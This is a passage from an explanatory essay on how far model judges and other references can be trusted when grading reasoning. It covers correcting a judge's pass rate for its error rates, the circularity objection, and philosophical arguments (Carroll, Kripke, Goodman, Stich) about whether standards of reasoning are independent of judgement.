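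Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 100 critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower out of 1. Before training, the model rated 29% of the 58 model-written critiques and 10% of the 42 human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high.

The original model may have been responding to fluent, confident writing, and training may have only taught it to distrust that style. Selection could also explain some of the difference between the two groups, because model judges had filtered the model-written critiques for LMCA, and this filtering favours critiques that judges overrate.

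To test whether the judge relied on style, the researchers had the critiques reworded and translated into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model on the reworded versions. On the translations it did worse than the original model in two of the five train-test splits, though when the researchers trained for longer on one split, its error on the translations fell from 0.098 to 0.055. The judge evidently hadn't just memorised particular wording, but the researchers acknowledge that a cue such as an overconfident claim can survive both paraphrase and translation.

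None of these tests can show that the ratings are right, and a judge trained on those ratings would also learn any preferences that LMCA's raters share.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's traces. Tests on labelled traces have shown that it accepts 95% of good traces and rejects 60% of bad ones, which means that it accepts the other 40%. If θ is the true share of good traces, then

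0.70 = 0.95θ + 0.40(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the general correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (pass rate + share of bad rejected − 1) ÷ (share of good accepted + share of bad rejected − 1)

If a judge passes 70% of all traces, and it passes 95% of good traces and rejects 60% of bad ones, then the share of good traces is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%. Of 1,000 traces, about 545 are good, and the judge passes 518 of them. It also passes 182 of the 455 bad ones, for a total of 700.

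*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to model judges and shows how to calculate the correction's uncertainty. The two error rates have to come from another reference, usually human-labelled traces, and a small labelled set gives imprecise rates. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled traces, the 95% confidence interval for the example runs from about 46% to 64%, no matter how many traces the judge grades.

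The evaluator would do better to skip the judge and have people label 200 traces chosen at random from the test itself, which would give an interval of about 48% to 61%. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad traces must be right more than about 85% of the time to beat using the labels directly. None of the judges they tried reached the required accuracy on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models' replies, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on an easier benchmark.

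The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the traces being graded as for the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where this assumption fails. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With a second judge, the corrected scores put Gemma 21.8 points behind.

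Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it grades and reporting them with the results. With separate rates and a different estimator, both judges put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, which overstates its lead. No correction works well when a judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad, as with Gemma's biology answers.

VAIR suggests that a judge's error rates can also change with the model being judged. GPT-5 caught nearly all flawed solutions with wrong answers but only about half of those with right answers. If an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on a weak model, most of whose flawed traces end in wrong answers, the judge will seem to miss few flaws. A stronger model's flawed traces may mostly end in right answers, and the same judge will pass a much larger share of them.

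### The circularity objection

Suppose the evaluator in the example has no human labels and uses a second model to label the calibration traces. If the second model accepts the same bad traces as the judge because it misses the same flaws, the judge will seem to make no errors, and the corrected pass rate will still be 70%. The circularity objection applies here because using one model to certify another's reasoning assumes that models can recognise good reasoning, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out.

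Studies sometimes rely on language models at several steps of an evaluation. Naik and colleagues report that their specialised prompts together led GPT-OSS-120B to the correct error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had written the descriptions of the correct errors, using correct proofs and marking guidelines, and GPT-OSS-120B itself judged whether the errors it found matched those descriptions. The researchers inspected 15 of the descriptions.

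The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A judge might therefore be reliable on problems it couldn't solve, and a weaker model could check a stronger one.

Some of the evidence supports this. Naik and colleagues' small models came within about 10 points of the frontier models as judges, although frontier models are much better at solving such problems. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also reports that a judge doesn't need a strong base model for pass/fail grading against a reference solution. But someone had to produce that solution, and it supplies some of the reasoning the judge would otherwise have to do.

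On VAIR, however, the models solved nearly all the problems but caught far fewer of the flaws. They also wrote more when grading flawed solutions than when solving the problems, whereas people were quicker at grading than at solving. A model can check an answer, as in the factorisation example, by working it out for itself. Checking an argument requires judging whether the written steps justify each line, and a judge that can fill a gap itself may overlook it.

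The claim that checking is easier doesn't show that any particular judge is reliable. A better answer to the objection of circularity is to measure the judge's errors on traces like the ones it will grade, using labels that don't come from a similar model. The experts' marks in Ma and colleagues' study provide such labels, as do most of the planted flaws in VAIR.

This answer works only when such labels exist. If no expert has time to read a research proof, an evaluator could still test the judge by planting errors in similar proofs that experts or a proof checker have approved. But the judge might do worse on the errors that models make naturally. Someone would also have to decide which of the planted changes break the argument, as with Henry's bike trip.

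## Whether the standard can be independent of human and model judgement

An evaluator can test a model judge on proofs with planted errors, but someone still has to decide which of the errors matter. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument that no standard for reasoning is independent of judgement:

1. To score an inference, an evaluator has to fix what it claims and which rules license it.
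2. Fixing these takes judgement that the rules do not settle.
3. A standard that rests on judgement gives verdicts that depend on judgement.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. In the puzzle about Erin, somebody has to decide whether unprovable statements count as false or as unknown before anybody can say whether "Erin is quiet" follows. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Carroll's regress

The classic support for premise 2 is a comic dialogue from 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, borrows a short argument from Euclid, which runs roughly as follows:

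- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: So those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks for D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. When Achilles warns that logic would "take you by the throat", the Tortoise has him write down another premise, E. Months later, Achilles is still writing, and has reached a thousand and one steps.

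Philosophers of logic now treat Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* as a classic, although it drew no reply in his lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017). The dialogue seems to show that stating a rule isn't enough to determine whether a particular step follows it. If a grader's guidelines list the permitted rules, she still has to judge whether a step is an instance of one of them. A further guideline about recognising instances would only give her another rule to apply.

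The usual reply is that Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to write C down as a premise. A rule of inference is something a reasoner follows, and it doesn't have to appear among the premises. Platonic Realms' *Carroll’s Paradox* concludes that a logic needs rules for deriving consequences as well as axioms. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who held that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

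The Lean proof that a bicycle has an engine illustrates the reply. Its premises are h1 (every vehicle has an engine) and h2 (the bicycle is a vehicle), and the proof, "h1 b h2", applies h1 to the bicycle, b, and then to h2. Carroll's C would be an extra premise, h3 (if h1 and h2 hold, the bicycle has an engine). The proof could then be "h3 h1 h2", but this still applies one premise to others. Adding D as h4 gives "h4 h1 h2 h3", which needs one more application. However many premises are added, the kernel still has to apply them, and it can do so because its programmers built that operation into the code.

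This stops the regress, but part of premise 2 still holds, because somebody decided which operations to build into the kernel and nothing in the dialogue would compel the Tortoise to choose the same ones. But an evaluator doesn't need to persuade him, since it is enough that his refusal to accept Z breaks the rule she is using.

### Kripke on following a rule

Saul Kripke raised a deeper problem in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both functions. The problem is to explain what makes 125 the answer that accords with her rule, and 5 a mistake.

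A pupil might say that she meant to count two heaps together, but a sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Her habits don't settle which rule she meant either, because she also tends to make mistakes, and an answer is a mistake only relative to that rule. The problem applies equally to Lean's kernel, because any computer can break down, and calling an output a malfunction requires knowing which function the builders intended.

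On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about the woman alone answers the sceptic, and explains talk of rules by the way a community agrees in its answers. In Kripke's account, this agreement explains when people may properly say that someone means addition. Kripke rejects the interpretation that it also defines the sum of two numbers as whatever most people would answer. If 68 + 57 were 125 because people say so, even sums would lack independence of fact.

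Many philosophers also reject the sceptic's demand. Wittgenstein himself wrote that one can grasp a rule without interpreting it, which resembles the reply to Carroll. The puzzle doesn't help us choose between references, because it applies to all language, including the words "judgement" and "depend" in the argument against independence. If it works, it undermines an expert's rating as much as a proof checker's output.

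### Rules that rival logics share

Another reply to premise 2 is that the choice of rules often makes no difference. Relevance logicians reject disjunctive syllogism, and intuitionists reject the law that every statement is either true or false. But both agree with classical logicians that A follows from "A and B" and that 20 + 40 is 60.

The shared core is smaller than one might expect. In 1985 Vann McGee challenged even the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", with an example from the 1980 US presidential election. Polls had put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, the other Republican, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. They also had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win,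 Anderson would. McGee's example needs one "if" inside another, so it doesn't cast doubt on the bicycle argument.

A sceptic can also ask who decides which rival logics are serious. If logicians dismiss any system that lacks the step from "A and B" to A, the remaining systems' agreement on that step proves little. This is a fair objection to treating the overlap between these logics as proof that the rules are right. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that an evaluator marking ordinary sums would reach the same verdicts under any logic that mathematicians use.

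### Choosing a unit

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. People chose the metre and could have chosen another unit, but that doesn't make the length of a table a matter of opinion.

The comparison with units of measurement is imperfect. Changing the unit never produces a real disagreement, because two metres converts to about 6.6 feet by a fixed ratio, but switching from the closed-world to the open-world convention changes the answer about Erin from True to Unknown. An evaluator can still state the convention along with the verdict. "Under the closed-world convention, it follows that Erin is quiet" is true, and someone who prefers the open-world convention can agree with it.

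Verdicts can also go against the people who set the standard. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms that he took to be truths of logic. He chose the axioms and the rules himself, and he judged the system to be sound. In 1902, when the second volume of his work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him, showing that the axioms led to a contradiction. On a much smaller scale, some of the stories in FOLIO contradict themselves. Their writers evidently didn't notice, and the contradictions emerged when a model proved both a conclusion and its negation.

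So "depend" has two meanings in premise 3. A standard can depend on judgement for the question an evaluator asks about an inference without depending on it for the answer. The premise still applies when the scoring itself requires judgement. First Proof's referees, for example, were still deciding what the standard required as they read each solution and chose whether a gap called for minor or major revisions.

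The argument therefore refutes only one of the three senses of independence, independence of specification. Independence of scoring still holds wherever a program can apply the standard, and independence of fact wherever the question, once fixed, has an answer that isn't determined by what anyone thinks.

Even when a program generates arithmetic problems at random and computes the answer key, the specification of a correct answer depends on human judgement, because a programmer had to choose the operations and what they mean. For example, the `%` operator gives the remainder of −7 divided by 3 as 2 in Python and −1 in C. Both are defensible, since −7 = 3 × (−3) + 2 and −7 = 3 × (−2) − 1.

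### Goodman's mutual adjustment

If somebody has to choose the rules, that choice needs a defence. Nelson Goodman offered one in the 1950s, which *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (Stich, 1988) quotes at length. Goodman said that people amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it violates a rule they are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this looks circular, but he thought that the resulting agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification either needed. John Rawls later called this agreement reflective equilibrium.

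Suppose a student finds the fire-engine argument convincing and adopts its form as a rule: all A are B, some B are C, so some A are C. She then notices that the rule would let her infer that some cats are dogs, because all cats are animals and some animals are dogs. She drops the rule and stops accepting the fire-engine argument. The conclusion that bicycles have engines also sounds absurd to her, but she trusts the rule behind that argument, so she instead accepts the argument as valid and attributes the absurdity to a false premise.

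Stich points out that Goodman can be read as saying either that reflective equilibrium is what makes a rule justified, or that it is only good evidence that the rule is justified. On the first reading, a rule's correctness consists in people's considered judgements, so independence of fact would fail for the rules themselves. On the second, everyone could be wrong about which rules are justified.

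### Justifying the gambler's fallacy

Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, argue against the first reading using the gambler's fallacy, the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it has failed to appear. Many people bet this way and would probably endorse the principle if asked. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, endorsed it for dice in a logic textbook (revised edition 1874). His rule and his inferences agreed, so Goodman's account seems to imply that both were justified.

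Another of their examples concerns a medical treatment. Of 664 treated patients, 581 recovered, and of 328 untreated patients, 287 did. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, but many people who see figures like these conclude that the treatment works, because most treated patients recovered. They also endorse the rule behind this conclusion.

A defender of Goodman can reply that these equilibria are unstable, because people give up such rules once someone explains the mistake. Stich and Nisbett answer that people can be talked into bad rules too. They made a few people who rejected the gambler's fallacy doubt that they were right to, by arguing that heads and tails must even out in the long run, so a streak of heads has to bring extra tails later.

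A student can find the flaw in that argument with a little arithmetic. Suppose ten heads in a row are followed by 1,000 tosses that bring 500 heads and 500 tails. The share of heads is then 510 out of 1,010, or 50.5%, so the proportions have nearly evened out without any extra tails. Only a good explanation survives this kind of checking, so the two sorts of teaching are less alike than Stich and Nisbett suggest. They can still reply that some students would never do the arithmetic.

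Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, defend a wider version of the method, in which rules must also fit a person's background theories. Someone who is justified in accepting probability theory then has grounds to reject the gambler's fallacy. They add that justification is relative to a person's situation, so it is too much to demand that the method never lead anyone to a bad rule. A reasoner's beliefs may therefore excuse a bad inference, as they may in Coppée's case, but an evaluator still wants to know whether the inference is correct.

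### Experts and ordinary intuition

Stich and Nisbett first suggest replacing the gambler's equilibrium with that of experts, so that a rule is justified if it fits the reflective practice of the people whom society recognises as authorities on inference. They then reject this proposal as only nearly right. Someone who says "the experts are wrong, and this rule is justified" may be foolish, but he isn't contradicting himself, as he would be if "justified" meant "in accordance with expert practice". In their final account, "justified" means in accordance with the reflective practice of whichever group the speaker considers appropriate. Some disputes about justification would then have no rational resolution, and factors such as social power and historical accident would decide them.

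In his 1988 paper, Stich adds that experts could conceivably come to endorse absurd rules. Coppée's textbook is close to a real case.

*Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2012; first published in 1981) defends ordinary people's reasoning, and *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) sets out Cohen's argument. On this view, a theory of how people ought to reason has to be based on their intuitions about particular cases, much as linguists base a grammar on speakers' intuitions about sentences. Psychologists have to use the same intuitions to describe people's underlying competence, so the two theories must match. Experiments can therefore reveal slips of attention or memory, but never a defective competence. Only 5 of 128 university students answered one version of Wason's card problem correctly, and Cohen could attribute the other 123 students' errors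 to such slips.

Stich objects that people may differ in their competence at reasoning, just as they speak different languages. An evaluator has to choose between two incompatible ways of estimating a probability, though nobody has to choose between French and English grammar. Choosing the majority's way wouldn't help, because most people expect the children of two very tall parents to be about as tall, relative to their generation, as their parents were, when on average they are shorter.

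Cohen's account suits questions about what a sentence conveys, because the meaning of "can be very helpful" depends on how people use the words. It suits probability much less well. A fair coin is as likely to land heads four times in a row as to land heads three times and then tails. A gambler who recorded the tosses that followed three heads would find tails about half the time, whatever anyone expected.

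The example favours reading reflective equilibrium as evidence that a rule is correct. People can select rules only by using judgement, including their judgement of proofs and records, but a rule they select can still be wrong. Stich himself thinks a community can assess its standards of reasoning by other things it values, such as having true beliefs or being able to predict nature. These are demanding tests for deduction and probability, but it is much less clear what the test would be for an argument about free will.

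### The references compared

The table rates each kind of reference on the three senses of independence.

| Reference | Scoring | Specification | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Yes, if a program compares answers | No | Yes, in mathematics |
| Human step labels | No | No | Yes for validity, partly for omitted steps |
| Machine-checked proof | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert grades of proofs | No | No | Mostly |
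| Expert ratings of philosophical arguments | No | No | Partly |
| Consistency checks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forecast outcomes | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Model judge | No | No | Depends on what it grades |

A "Yes" under "Fact" means that the true answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which gives critics a way to correct the reference if it is wrong. The reference can still be inaccurate. For example, a third of FrontierMath's original problems had suspected fatal errors.

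Expert ratings of philosophical arguments are partly independent of human and model judgement, because they cover different kinds of questions. There is a definite answer to whether the argument about Aunt Dahlia contains a hidden moral premise, but how much detail a critique needs to refute a position seems to be largely a convention among the raters.

The "Specification" column has the same entry for every reference, but some of the judgements behind it are more worrying than others. If a formal statement enters a shared library before anyone has offered a proof, nobody can have worded it to fit one. An evaluator who publicly decides what counts as correct before seeing the model's answer still uses judgement, but has fewer chances to favour a particular result.

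### Agreement between references

Evaluators can also compare references with one another. Suppose two references each label 1,000 steps as correct or incorrect, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second will also mislabel about 10 of the 100 steps that the first mislabels. The table shows how the value of their agreement changes if they share more errors.

| Steps both get wrong | Steps on which they agree | Agreed labels that are right |
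|---|---|---|
| 10 | 820 | 98.8% |
| 50 | 900 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90.0% |

When two references make unrelated errors, their agreement is strong evidence that a label is right. The more errors they share, the more often they agree and the weaker that evidence becomes. Suppose two references mark 1,000 steps as correct or incorrect and agree on 900. If each gets 100 steps wrong, they share 50 errors, and 94.4% of the agreed labels are right. If each gets about 53 wrong and their errors are unrelated, 99.7% of the agreed labels are right. An evaluator usually doesn't know the error rates, so she can't work out from the rate of agreement how many errors the references share. Adding more references of the same kind doesn't remove the shared errors. If every judge of a certain type gets the same 50 steps wrong, a majority vote among a hundred such judges will also be wrong about all 50.

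Combining references that fail for different reasons is therefore more useful than adding copies of one reference. Labels from sampled continuations are wrong when a model recovers from a bad step or fails after a good one, while a model that reads the step may overlook an error in it. This probably helps explain why Zhang and colleagues got better results by training only on solutions where the two methods agreed.

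References that seem independent often share a component. Six proof kernels written by different people can rule out most bugs in any one of them, but they all check the same formal statement, so their agreement is no evidence that the statement is right. Experts who consult a reference solution may repeat its mistakes. Even references with nothing else in common can err together on unusually hard items.

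Model judges are at particular risk of sharing errors because developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output. Using judges from different companies may not prevent this. In Ma and colleagues' study, judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all marked Gemini's proofs too generously, so averaging their marks would have left the proofs overrated.

Shared schooling can also lead people to agree on a mistake. Students who learned about dice from Coppée's textbook would have agreed with one another, and with their professor, that a number that had not come up was becoming more likely. A common defence of philosophers is that their training protects them from the mistakes undergraduates make about thought experiments. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that this is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence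 from outside the profession's own agreement.

Mathematicians also share much of their training, but they can often show one another why a verdict is right. When a First Proof referee noticed that one side of an inequality grows as c⁴ and the other as c⁵, colleagues could repeat the calculation. A philosopher can explain why they find the comparison between two people without legs compelling, but a colleague with the same training may find it compelling only because they learned to value the same kind of example.
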